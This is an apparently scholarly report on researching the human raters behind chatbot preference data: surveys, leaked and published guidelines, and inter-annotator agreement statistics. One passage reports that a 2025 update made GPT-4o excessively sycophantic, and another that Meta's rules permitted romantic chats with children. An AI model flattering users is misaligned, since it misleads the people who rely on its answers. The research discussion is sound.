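Economists call the lowest and highest figures worst-case bounds. The gap between them always equals the refusal rate, which was 62% in Kenya and 71% in Colombia. Longer or better interviews with the people who agreed can't narrow it, so researchers would have to learn something about those who refused, perhaps by offering them one anonymous question instead of an interview. If half of Kenya's 68 refusers had answered it, the gap would have shrunk from 62 percentage points to 31.

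The bounds cover only the workers Equidem approached, and they assume that everyone who spoke answered accurately. They don't extend to other workers in Kenya or Colombia, who may differ from the people a labor-rights group would find, or to raters for frontier labs in general, since many of the people Equidem approached moderated social media.

It isn't clear which end of the range is more realistic. Organizers told Equidem that workers refused interviews because they feared their NDAs. If the workers whose reviewers punish them most harshly are also the most afraid, as they may be, the true share would be above 80%. But workers with no complaints have little reason to risk losing their accounts for an interview, which would lower the true share.

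Some satisfied raters talk to reporters. Mercor contractors in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) called their pay excellent. An article about high earnings and a campaign against abuse will attract different raters, and neither group is representative.

AlgorithmWatch's interviews have a similar gap. If its reporters interviewed 50 of 200 people, the bounds on any finding would be 75 percentage points apart. Nobody can calculate useful bounds for the union survey. The union tested the questions on its own members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through workers' networks, so the number of people who saw it and ignored it is unknown.

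The survey found that 86% of workers find the standards unclear. With a random sample of 160, that figure would probably be accurate to within about five percentage points, but the margin doesn't apply to volunteers, who may have answered because unclear standards had cost them money. The report's summary also says that 87% are regularly assigned tasks they aren't trained for, but in the detailed answers 83% said this happened at least monthly, and nearly half of those workers said only "sometimes". The survey is good evidence that confusion exists at many vendors, but it doesn't reliably show how many raters experience it.

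Some academics have tried to reduce refusals by changing who asks the questions. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany researched their own workplaces with their colleagues. A rater may tell a coworker about a rule she would never mention to a stranger, and the coworker will recognize terms that an outsider might misunderstand. But a coworker chooses whom to ask, often among friends, and both may want the study to improve their conditions, so this method is better for discovering practices than for estimating how common they are.

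### How reporters check an account

Journalists can't remove selection bias either, but they can check whether one person's account is true. They usually start by confirming that the source did the work, using evidence such as a contract, payment records or a screenshot of the worker's dashboard. They then look for a record of the event and other witnesses, and ask the company for its version.

Fraizer's reporting for The Nation draws on records of what managers said, so readers don't have to rely on the memories of two raters, Ricardo Levario of GlobalLogic and Michael Bailey. Levario had distributed the union survey to coworkers. Fraizer reviewed a recording of a staff meeting in which a manager discouraged talk about money, days off and benefits, and obtained an exchange between Bailey and a team leader. Google replied that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, was responsible for conditions,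 and neither disputed nor confirmed the recordings. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

AlgorithmWatch's reporters found a second witness to unpaid tasks, obtained an internal document that listed Google as an Outlier client, and compared workers' accounts with a lawsuit against Outlier's parent company. Both the accounts and the lawsuit included the same claims of unpaid training and overtime. This agreement supports the workers' accounts, but allegations in a lawsuit are also testimony until a court has tested them, and workers may have read the complaint before they spoke.

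The contractor who admitted using AI gave Cox a document about the "authenticity" of the work, which Cox says the contractor "presented as" a termination letter. Even a skeptical reader could accept Mercor's reply, because the company confirmed both the rule against using AI and the penalty. For an earlier article, *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) examined instruction guides, chat channels and real users' prompts, and learned that contractors summarize what the user wants before they rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI acknowledged that personal details can get past its privacy filter, and Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review too.

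The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that OpenAI investigated Equidem's claims and found no evidence to support them. OpenAI may have had access to contracts and records that Equidem lacked. It may also have asked its vendors, whose workers would have had the same reasons to keep quiet that Equidem encountered. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI examined, so they can't give its denial much weight in either direction.

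All these checks work best on events that leave a record, and a moral judgment often doesn't. A payment can prove that a rater worked on a project in May, and a screenshot that she chose answer B, but neither can prove that she chose it because she thought honesty would be cruel. Even if she is sincere when she gives that reason, she may have put it together for the reporter.

Academic researchers usually get an ethics board's approval, ask everyone similar questions, and compare all the interviews, including those that don't fit their expectations. They seldom ask a company to respond to an individual worker's account. Reporters are more likely to investigate one claim until it is safe to publish, and to leave out people whose experience was ordinary.

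The difference between evidence about a project and evidence about a rater's beliefs matters most when the rater is mistaken. Suppose she says that reviewers reject every white lie, but the guideline permits some. A reporter who published her statement as fact would be wrong, but a sociologist could use it, because a rater who believes in the rule will probably follow it. Raters are the best available witnesses to what they thought the rule was and what they feared would happen if they broke it, even when they are wrong about the rule itself.

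### Anonymity

Most raters speak anonymously, with good reason. Gruber (2023) quotes The Verge as explaining that most of the workers it interviewed asked for pseudonyms because they feared losing access to the platforms. Cox asked potential sources to use a device that didn't belong to their employer, and didn't quote any prompts from Project Lily because doing so could identify who had supplied them.

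GlobalLogic fired two named organizers, Levario and Bailey, an outcome other raters want to avoid. It fired Levario hours after he received a reply to a whistleblower complaint. Bailey recorded his own disciplinary meeting, with consent, and shared the audio in a private chat for union members. He was fired after a team leader got into the chat and saw the recording. Both filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, which could not act at the time because it had too few members.

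Protecting a source also removes details that readers need. Nobody outside 404 Media, where Cox published, can read the Project Lily prompts and judge whether any posed a moral problem. The union's researchers attribute several quotations to "a former Outlier worker", who could be one person or several. Another outlet may have interviewed the same person, especially if both found sources through the same organizer. The number of articles that mention a practice is therefore a poor guide to how many raters have described it.

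Naming raters makes their accounts easier to check, but it also affects which raters can speak. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, four freelance journalists in the United States, Canada, India and Germany described their AI work under their own names, so a reader could in principle confirm that they held those jobs. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI, where she corrected the tone of answers from Grok, the company's chatbot, and checked what it said about politics and crime. She said Grok was meant to be as truth-seeking as possible, and that breaking news made this difficult.

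Khan's work must have involved judgments about fairness and harm, but she doesn't mention a rule she opposed or a reviewer who overruled her. She may not have had such a conflict, or she may have left it out because the article is mainly about journalists' careers or because she kept to what she could safely say about a former employer. A researcher could compare her account with those of anonymous xAI trainers before treating the lack of complaints as evidence of agreement.

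### After the rating leaves the screen

Raters know least about what happened to their ratings. One worker in the union's study had labeled satellite images without learning what the work was for, and wanted to see the end product to be sure it was "not something horrible". The Verge's 2023 investigation found that most annotators were similarly uninformed because of code names and the division of labor.

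A rater can therefore describe her work accurately and still be wrong about its effect. If she rejected hundreds of flattering answers and ChatGPT later flattered people less, her work may not have been the cause, though she might reasonably think it was. OpenAI could have discarded her batch, used it only to test a model, or changed ChatGPT's behavior by another method. Khan was closer to the model than most raters because she worked for xAI itself, and she traced how Grok had arrived at particular answers. She could say what she had corrected, but not how much of her work went into the next version of Grok.

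## What leaked and published guidelines reveal

When a guideline becomes public, researchers can check a rater's account of a rule against the rule's wording. Vendors have left some guidelines at publicly accessible links, workers have passed others to reporters, and a few companies have published theirs. These documents are the best evidence about instruction, the first stage of a rating, but they are easy to misread because many of the leaked ones lack a clear author, client or date.

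### Six questions to ask first

The table lists questions a researcher should try to answer before using a guideline as evidence. She will rarely be able to answer them all, but she can say which ones remain open.

| Question | Where to look | Likely mistake if she doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Branding, comments in the margin, the company's reply to reporters | Treating a vendor's rule as a lab's |
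| For which client? | Product names, court filings, a second source | Connecting the rule to the wrong model |
| When? | Edit dates, names of products that have since changed | Taking an old rule for a current one |
| Was it in force? | Raters who worked at the time, records of tasks | Mistaking a draft or an experiment for policy |
| Which version did raters see? | Version history, announcements in the project's chat | Missing a later ruling that reversed the rule |
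| How did anyone check compliance? | Reviewers' instructions, test items, rejection messages | Assuming that raters obeyed |

The evidence a researcher needs depends on her claim. To show that some raters had to apply a rule about white lies, she needs to know that the rule was in force, but not who the client was. To show that the rule shaped Claude or Gemini, she needs the client's name and evidence of how the lab used the ratings, and no guideline contains that evidence.

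### Surge AI's safety guidance

Surge AI, an American vendor whose clients include Google and OpenAI, hires raters through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation.Tech. Blum (2025), in *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public*, reported for Inc. magazine that Surge had left an 83-page guideline open to anyone with the link. The guideline, titled "Updated Safety Guidance", covered medical advice, sexual content, violence, hate speech and many other topics.

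The introduction told raters that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before. It then warned that a rater who marked an answer as unsafe, but personally thought it was fine, "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". This makes the rater's own moral view a test of whether she has understood the rule when she marks an answer as unsafe, but Blum quotes no similar advice for when she passes an answer she personally finds wrong.

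In an invented example, two raters read the rules the same way, and each at first marks 40 of 100 borderline answers as unsafe. One personally thinks 15 of her 40 are fine, so she follows the warning and changes those, which leaves 25. The other objects to all 40 and changes none. Their final counts differ only because of their own moral views. A researcher who saw 83 pages of rules might have assumed that there was little room for such views.

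Surge's examples also require more judgment than they first seem to. Surge told raters that a chatbot should turn down a request for an essay accusing all gay people of pushing a "gay agenda", but may answer a request for a good joke about gay people. The essay would have to endorse a hostile generalization, while a joke can be harmless, and Surge suggested one about straight and gay French fries. Raters therefore have to judge the joke itself rather than the request, and people disagree about which jokes are insulting.

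The rules on crime depend more on wording. The chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may give a general answer to "how do people break into office buildings?" A burglar could ask the second question. The rule makes more sense as a limit on detail, since the permitted answer is a high-level one about avoiding security and finding unsecured entrances. Two raters could still disagree about how much detail a "high-level" answer can include.

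The rule on medicine would have mattered most for the daughter whose father has dementia. Surge's guidance prohibited medical advice in all cases and told raters to prefer a short disclaimer that refers the user to a professional. If a rater classed the daughter's question as medical, answers A and B would both break the rule, and the rater would never have to choose between honesty and kindness. If she classed it as a family matter, the rule wouldn't apply. The choice of category, which she might make in a second, would hide her main moral decision.

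Surge told raters to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, who researches digital labor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Blum that this reflects a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking. He may be right, but the instruction is weak evidence for that because it is about sorting content. A company that worried a great deal about AI takeover could still decide that a chatbot does no harm by discussing it.

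Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", but it was dated July 16, 2024, almost exactly a year before the article. The stated age and the date are partly compatible if Surge wrote the first version much earlier and kept revising it, or if someone made a trivial edit in 2024. But raters could have opened the current version as recently as a year before the article, so for a researcher's purposes the document is not several years old.

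The second half of Surge's reply is harder to test. The guidance tells workers how to mark answers, which fits a paid project for a client, but a vendor running its own experiment would also need to instruct its raters. Blum quotes no passage that names a client. Futurism retold the story soon afterward and described Surge as a firm that hires people to train models "like Anthropic's Claude". A hurried reader could conclude that these were Claude's rules, but Futurism had no evidence of its own about the document, so its article doesn't make a link to any lab more likely.

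On the six questions, the author is Surge, which did not deny writing the document, and the date is reasonably clear. The client is unknown, and Surge disputes that the guidance was ever used commercially. Blum's excerpts total a few hundred words from 83 pages, and reporters tend to pick vivid passages. Surge took the document down after Inc. called, so outsiders can't check whether the other pages addressed honesty toward a confused parent.

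### The files Scale AI left open

A month earlier, Business Insider had found a much larger set of documents from Surge's rival Scale AI. According to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025), its reporters saw 85 Google Docs files with thousands of pages of instructions, training data and project material for Google, Meta and xAI. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google that described weaknesses in its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for dealing with them.

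These files identify the client more clearly than Surge's guidance does, because Scale left Google's branding on some of them despite trying to disguise its clients. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, so a manual that discusses Bard probably dates from before then and would be poor evidence of what Gemini's raters read in 2025.

It is less certain that reporters saw the original wording, because anyone with the link could edit some of the files. Google Docs keeps a history of edits, but a visitor with read-only access usually can't see it. There is no sign that anyone tampered with these files. Even so, a researcher relying on one surprising sentence should look for the same rule in a second file or ask a rater who worked on the project.

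Many of the instructions had little to do with ethics. Meta's included standards for how expressive a voice should sound, and xAI's "Project Xylophone" used 700 prompts to improve conversation on a wide range of topics. But rules about style can have moral implications. Business Insider also reported, for example, on Google and Meta projects to make their chatbots less "preachy".

Under a rule like that, a rater might mark down answer A, which urges the daughter to be honest with her father, because it sounds like a lecture. The data would then show a preference for answer B, the gentle lie. An outsider might conclude that the rater approves of lying to people with dementia, when she was only following a rule about tone. To check, a researcher could ask raters to compare short, plain versions of both answers, without the lecturing tone. If they still chose the lie, tone would no longer explain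 the choice.

### A list that Anthropic said it had never seen

In July 2025, Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's workers could and couldn't use while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. Price (2025), in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*, reports more than 120 permitted sites, including those of ten American universities. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* adds that Surge barred more than 50 others, among them Reddit, The New York Times and Stanford University. All of these details come from Business Insider's reporting on a single spreadsheet.

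Anthropic replied that a vendor had created the document "without our involvement" and that Anthropic had not known the list existed. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* includes the full statement and reports that Surge declined to comment on this point. Anthropic had a reason to distance itself from the list, because many of the permitted sites restrict the use of their content. But its account is plausible, since a lab might ask only for reliable sources and let the vendor choose them.

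If Anthropic is right, raters worked under a rule that the lab had neither written nor approved, but that would still have affected the data. A worker answering the daughter could have drawn on the Mayo Clinic, which was on the permitted list, but not on a Reddit forum where people describe caring for their own parents. Doctors and relatives may well give different advice about telling a grieving man the truth. By restricting sources, perhaps to avoid copyright trouble, Surge would then have determined whose experience informed the answers, and Anthropic couldn't have discovered this by rereading its own instructions.

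A leaked Meta document shows the opposite case, in which the lab is clearly responsible. Reuters obtained Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" in August 2025. *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (Willison, 2025) quotes Reuters' description of a text of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behavior for Meta's staff and contractors. The Marketing AI Institute, a training company, notes that Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it was revising the rules. The rules had allowed romantic conversations with children, and false medical claims if they included a disclaimer.

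Meta confirmed who wrote the standards and for whom, but they still aren't a guideline for comparing answers. Reuters reported that they set out what Meta would tolerate, not what it considered ideal. Both answers to the daughter could be tolerable, and a list of things to forbid wouldn't help a rater choose between them.

### Guidelines published on purpose

Published guidelines leave little doubt about who wrote them and when, but a reader can still apply them to the wrong task. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains one of the clearest examples. Its appendix includes an excerpt from the instructions labelers used for the model's final evaluation. Under those instructions, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outranked helpfulness. Labelers could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and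 the subject was not a high-stakes one, such as therapy or medical advice.

OpenAI put helpfulness first when it collected the training data, so anyone who read the excerpt as the rule for collecting that data would get the order of priorities backward.

The excerpt also shows how much a clear definition can leave undecided. OpenAI defined a "truthful" answer as one that gives accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. Answer B advises the daughter to let her father believe something false, but she is the user and B doesn't mislead her, so the definition doesn't settle the case. OpenAI's definition of "harmless" did exclude bad real-world advice, but the rater still has to decide whether B is bad advice.

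Google's search guidelines are the longest-running example. In *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, Schwartz (2026) compares OpenAI's contractors with the thousands of people Google pays to test its search results and, more recently, its AI results. Google has published its raters' full instructions since 2015, after older versions leaked, and the 2025 editions run to about 180 pages. They include a log of changes, so a researcher can check what raters read in a given year.

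The guidelines also address moral judgment directly. Google tells raters to leave out their personal opinions, religious beliefs and political views, and to represent the people in their region instead. In Coyne's terms, raters are supposed to give evidence about a community, not their own verdict. A rater in Ohio who hates all deception is supposed to consider what people around her would want. If she doesn't know what her neighbors think about white lies to the sick, she will probably fall back on her own view.

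Google's published search guidelines can't stand in for its chatbot instructions. The search guidelines require very high standards of accuracy and expertise for pages that could affect someone's health or savings. But during the same period, in 2023, Google told some of the people who graded Bard's answers, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* repeats this from documents Bloomberg had obtained, and describes an example in which contractors had to judge Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug. A researcher who had only the search guidelines would have greatly overestimated how carefully raters checked medical answers.

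### Why OpenAI's Model Spec is a different kind of document

Labs also publish statements of how they want their models to behave. Since May 2024, OpenAI has done this in its Model Spec, which ranks the model's obligations and gives examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives its purpose as transparency and public discussion. Such a text is not necessarily the missing guideline, though OpenAI said when it first released the Spec that it intended to use it to guide the people who provide human feedback.

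But the Spec describes how the model should behave, while a rater needs to know what separates "better" from "slightly better", when to skip a question, how long to spend, and what to do if both answers break a rule. Someone at the lab or the vendor has to turn the principles into such instructions, and can add, drop or misunderstand something. OpenAI can also train a model directly on written principles, so a sentence in the Spec may affect ChatGPT even if no rater has read it.

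Cox quotes one such translation, the leaked instructions for Project Lily, in which contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. Under these instructions, an excellent answer shows an understanding of what the user wants, helps accurately, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents from the project are meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, which is also a goal of the Spec. But the rater still has to decide how much warmth is appropriate for a tired daughter and whether agreeing with her would be warm or sycophantic.

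The model may also fail to follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study that tests models against their developers' published rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which the Spec prohibited. OpenAI later attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If so, a researcher who tried to infer the raters' guideline from the model's behavior would have attributed to the raters a sycophancy that came partly from users.

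OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one but complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations favor the same answer. Raters' guidelines can be checked for the same problem. An example in which honesty, kindness and safety all favor one answer doesn't show which should take priority when they conflict. A researcher with 83 or 200 pages of guidelines should start by looking for examples in which following one rule means breaking another. If there are none, raters have had to settle those conflicts themselves or learn the answer from reviewers.

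### From the written rule to the rating

Even a complete, current guideline from a known lab only establishes what someone told raters to do, but those instructions can change what a rating means. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reposts an interview with a GlobalLogic worker on Google's projects. She chose whichever of two answers fitted the guidelines better, then rated any violations. The resulting preference data, by her account, records her reading of Google's preferences, which could differ entirely from her own.

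How well a rater follows the guidelines depends partly on time. Surge's guidance would take almost three hours to read at two minutes a page, and a rater with five minutes for a task can't look much up. She is likely to work from memory or from a colleague's summary.

Preference rating also depends on a second set of instructions, which tell reviewers how to check the work. These rarely become public. Cox obtained an example from an OpenAI project that deals with raters who secretly use AI. Reviewers may not use detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". In a chat channel, people posted doubtful examples and asked whether AI had written them, and one contractor said the answer was usually yes.

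That may be a reasonable way to catch cheating, but it means the standard reviewers applied came partly from the chat. Someone who read only the document would expect reviewers to weigh a pattern of evidence, and wouldn't know how readily they reached a verdict. The same could happen with a rule that permits white lies "in rare cases", if reviewers keep rejecting them.

A researcher can test for unwritten rules if she has the guideline and a few raters who will talk. She could show them invented cases that the guideline clearly allows and ask what they would expect a reviewer to do. If most expect a rejection, they have learned a rule that the guideline doesn't contain. She wouldn't need to show them the leaked text, so they wouldn't risk breaching their NDAs by confirming it.

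### Whether to use the documents at all

Researchers have little settled guidance on using leaked material. "Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin" (Daniel Thomas and colleagues, 2017) reviewed more than 20 published studies that used illicitly obtained data. It found that the studies dealt with the ethics inconsistently and sometimes ignored it, and that few recorded approval from an ethics board. Many also failed to identify the benefits that might have justified the work.

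Who could be hurt depends on how a document got out. Surge and Scale exposed their files by accident, so no rater broke a promise, and a reader who opened the link deceived nobody. In a leak such as Project Lily, the worker who shared the material could lose her job. In a theft such as the Mercor breach, the stolen material may include private details of people who had no say in its collection or release.

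The strongest reason to use guidelines is that they influence what chatbots tell a very large number of people, who have no other way to learn the rules. Willison understands why Meta kept its standards confidential but regrets it, because such texts are among the best documentation of how these systems should behave. Companies can fairly object that published rules may also help rivals and people who want to get around them. This objection is stronger against printing a whole manual than against quoting a sentence on hate speech, and it is weaker still if the company has already replaced the rule.

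Workers have more to lose. Scale's open files included spreadsheets of thousands of contractors' details, with private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks", and another listed people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". These lists would show researchers how a vendor judged its raters, but a rater on the list could lose her next job over a false accusation, and she never agreed to be studied. A researcher can report that such labels existed without keeping a copy of the names.

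Quoting can also expose an unnamed source. Suppose 10,000 raters can open one project's guide and 400 can open another's. A quotation from either guide alone leaves the company with hundreds of suspects. If a researcher quotes both and thanks a single source, the company needs to check only the people who worked on both projects, perhaps 12 people. A company can also give each group of raters slightly different wording, so that an exact quotation reveals the source's group. Paraphrasing is safer, as is omitting the version number and date, but readers need those details to judge the evidence. The researcher could give them in confidence to an editor or an ethics board.

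For most academic purposes, citing what a newspaper has already published is enough. The reporters have usually asked the company for a reply, and the researcher doesn't have to hold the files. But she can use only what the reporter chose to publish. Business Insider posted Surge's lists of websites publicly, so other people can check its account of them, but nobody outside Inc. and Surge can check Inc.'s account against most of the 83 pages.

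Researchers need to be more cautious with stolen files. Thieves can alter a document before releasing it, and a researcher who pays for one or praises the thieves gives others a reason to steal. In the United States, she may also be liable under trade-secret law if she discloses a secret she knows someone else obtained improperly, so she should get legal advice first. Citing a reputable outlet's report on a stolen guideline does little further harm if the outlet has verified the document and removed the personal data. Downloading the stolen Mercor files to look for a rule about white lies would mean handling contractors' private data, and it is hard to imagine a finding about moral judgment that would justify that.

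## What studies of annotator disagreement measure

A researcher without access to rating guidelines or a rater willing to talk can still ask several people to rate the same answers and count how often they differ. Researchers call these differences annotator disagreement when they treat them as data and not only as error. They can study it without a lab's permission, and the resulting numbers look much more reliable than interviews. But the numbers are easy to overinterpret, because very different behavior can produce the same figure.

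### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each compare 100 pairs of answers. In every pair, as with the question about the father with dementia, one answer recommends honesty and the other a kind lie. The raters make the same choice in 70 pairs, so their percent agreement is 70%. But two people tossing coins would match in about 50. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

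κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. The raters here beat chance by 20 percentage points out of a possible 50, so their kappa is 0.4.

Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other. If two raters each mark 90% of answers as safe, they would match by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the answers. If they match on 85%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Percent agreement can therefore make safety data look more reliable than it is when most of the answers are harmless.

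Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles missing ratings and scales with options such as "slightly better" and "much better". Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two raters above, that gives 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 0.40 again.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a study of how research papers on language technology describe their annotators, shows how much the correction matters. Its coders agreed 84.5% of the time on whether a paper reported annotators' pay, and equally often on whether it reported their country of residence, but alpha was 0.741 for pay and 0.336 for residence. Few papers mention residence, so coders who guessed "no" nearly every time would still have agreed on most papers. For country of origin, which hardly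 any paper reported, agreement was 88.7% and alpha was slightly below zero.

Agreement scores have no natural cutoff for what counts as good. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call their own average alpha of 0.585 decent, while Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on values of at least 0.8. On moral questions, a low score may not be a fault. Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability, whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, whether it captures what it is supposed to. Raters can agree perfectly because they all misread the question in the same way. Harvey and colleagues also note that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful when the task is to state a preference.

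They trace annotation problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. All five could occur on the dementia question. One rater might click the wrong button. Another might not know whether a rule about truth covers advice to lie to a third person. A third might need to know how advanced the father's illness is, which the daughter hasn't said. Others might disagree about white lies, and someone who has nursed a parent may see the case differently from someone who hasn't. All five lower kappa in the same way, but only the last two concern the raters' moral views.

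### Who disagrees about what

To get further, researchers use multilevel models, which estimate how much of the variation comes from the item, the individual rater and the rater's group. For pairs that set honesty against kindness, a simple version is

log-odds that a rater picks the honest answer = average + item + rater + group

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the log-odds scale. Suppose the average is 0, or a 50% chance of picking the honest answer. On one question, raters pick the honest answer more often than on most questions (+0.5). One rater's age group leans slightly toward honest answers (+0.2), and she leans strongly toward them (+1.3). The total is 2, so her predicted chance of picking the honest answer is 88%.

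The model also estimates how widely items, raters and groups vary. If, for example, the variance between groups were 0.1 and the variance between raters within a group were 0.9, group membership would account for a tenth of the lasting differences between people. The groups could differ reliably on average, but a rater's group would still be a poor guide to her view. A fuller model lets groups differ on some items and not others. For example, younger raters might object to lying to a parent but not to a boss.

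Real demographic effects tend to be modest. Hu and Collier, in "Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations" (2024), found that demographic, social and behavioral variables together explained less than 10% of the variance in existing datasets of subjective labels. The rest includes differences between items and noise as well as personal conviction. But a lab that balanced its raters by age, sex and country could still have a pool that was unusually strict about lying.

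Models of annotator disagreement need many raters per item to tell whether an unusual rating comes from the item or the rater. They also need many items per rater to tell whether the rating reflects a consistent view or a mistake. Ordinary training data often lacks both.

### The open datasets

The best-known early attempt to collect enough overlap is *DICES Dataset* (2023), a Google-led collection of more than 2.5 million safety ratings of only 1,340 conversations between people and chatbots. The smaller of its two parts has 731,850 ratings of 350 conversations, because 123 raters each gave every conversation 17 ratings. Those ratings come from about 43,000 readings of a conversation, which is still a large number but far smaller than the number of ratings. The ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable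 Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), which uses DICES as an example.

Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to the DICES data in "Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety" (2023). They found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A company that balanced its raters by gender and by ethnicity separately could miss these effects. The DICES researchers say that more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. The DICES raters also labeled conversations as safe or unsafe rather than choosing between two defensible answers.

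"The PRISM Alignment Dataset" (Kirk et al., 2024) is closer to preference rating. It links 1,500 people from 75 countries to 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. The researchers steered many of the conversations toward values and controversial subjects. Participants scored competing answers and filled in detailed profiles, so other researchers can check whether preferences vary with religion or nationality.

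PRISM let participants write their own questions, which made the conversations more realistic but makes groups of raters harder to compare. If Chileans score cautious answers higher than Britons do, the two groups may have different values, or the Chileans may have asked about riskier things. Both DICES and PRISM used chatbots that companies have since replaced. Both studies are still good evidence that people disagree about safety and values, but they are weaker evidence of how today's raters would judge today's answers.

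*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which addresses both design problems. The dataset has almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries, and 66% of the comparisons aren't in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's judgments of the same prompt.

Most usefully, Meta's researchers found that a model's candidate answers to a prompt are usually much alike, which limits what anyone can learn from people's choices between them. They therefore used negatively correlated sampling, which deliberately makes the candidates for each prompt differ from one another.

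Ordinary preference data probably understates moral disagreement because the answers being compared tend to be similar. A real chatbot asked the daughter's question might well produce two answers that both recommend gentle honesty. Raters who disagree completely about white lies could then agree on which is better written, and kappa would be high. Community Alignment may overstate moral disagreement, because it asks people to choose between answers that differ more than those most raters see at work.

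*compar:IA* (2026) presents a large open dataset from the French government's site for comparing chatbots, which collects questions and votes from the public, mostly in French. The dataset doesn't yet include information about users, such as broad categories or how familiar they are with AI, though this may be added later. The votes could therefore show that French users split over a white lie, but not which users took which side.

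Google researchers extended the DICES approach to images in 2025 with a dataset called DIVE. Raters from many combinations of age, gender and ethnicity judged images made from 1,000 prompts. What people considered harmful differed significantly between groups, and the differences depended on the context. This supports the earlier results on conversation, though judging a violent picture is quite different from deciding what a son or daughter owes a confused parent.

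Unlike a vendor's raters, people on all these open panels don't have their moral choices overruled or their accounts closed for an unusual opinion. The panels are therefore better than lab data for learning what people think, but worse for predicting the ratings a lab receives. Even if the two groups have the same views, 40% of a panel could favor the kind lie while a vendor's raters choose it 5% of the time.

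### What the labs published

The frontier labs' own figures come mostly from a short period that ended in 2022. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an optional, anonymous survey in which labelers came from many backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. The mix looked quite different in a similar survey by Ouyang and colleagues in 2022, where 53% of the 19 respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About 40 contractors worked on the project, so more than half are missing from these figures, and each respondent counts for over five percentage points.

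OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech, and used the replies in choosing a team. The replies are better evidence of a candidate's confidence than of whether a member of the group would agree with her.

*LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its chatbot of that name, also gives demographics for 116 people who labeled responses for safety. It acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers and that the pool might not reflect users.

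Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) includes the fullest table of worker demographics. Of 115 general crowdworkers, 82% were white and 52% were women. Of the 28 "select" workers whom the researchers kept on, 68% were white, one was Black and none was over 54. But these headcounts are misleading, because about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data when the researchers made their selection, or about 4% each on average. If a few of them were unusually tolerant of white lies, that would have influenced the model far more than the table suggests.

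The labs' agreement rates are harder to compare than they look:

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Approximate kappa if chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, screened labelers | Labelers with one another | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| OpenAI, unscreened labelers | Labelers with one another | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% | 0.26 |

The kappas are rough conversions, not figures the companies published, and OpenAI's labelers could also record ties. Anthropic's figure measures how often the workers agreed with the company's researchers, not with each other. Each worker judged pairs that came up in their own conversations, so the researchers had to check about 320 comparisons separately.

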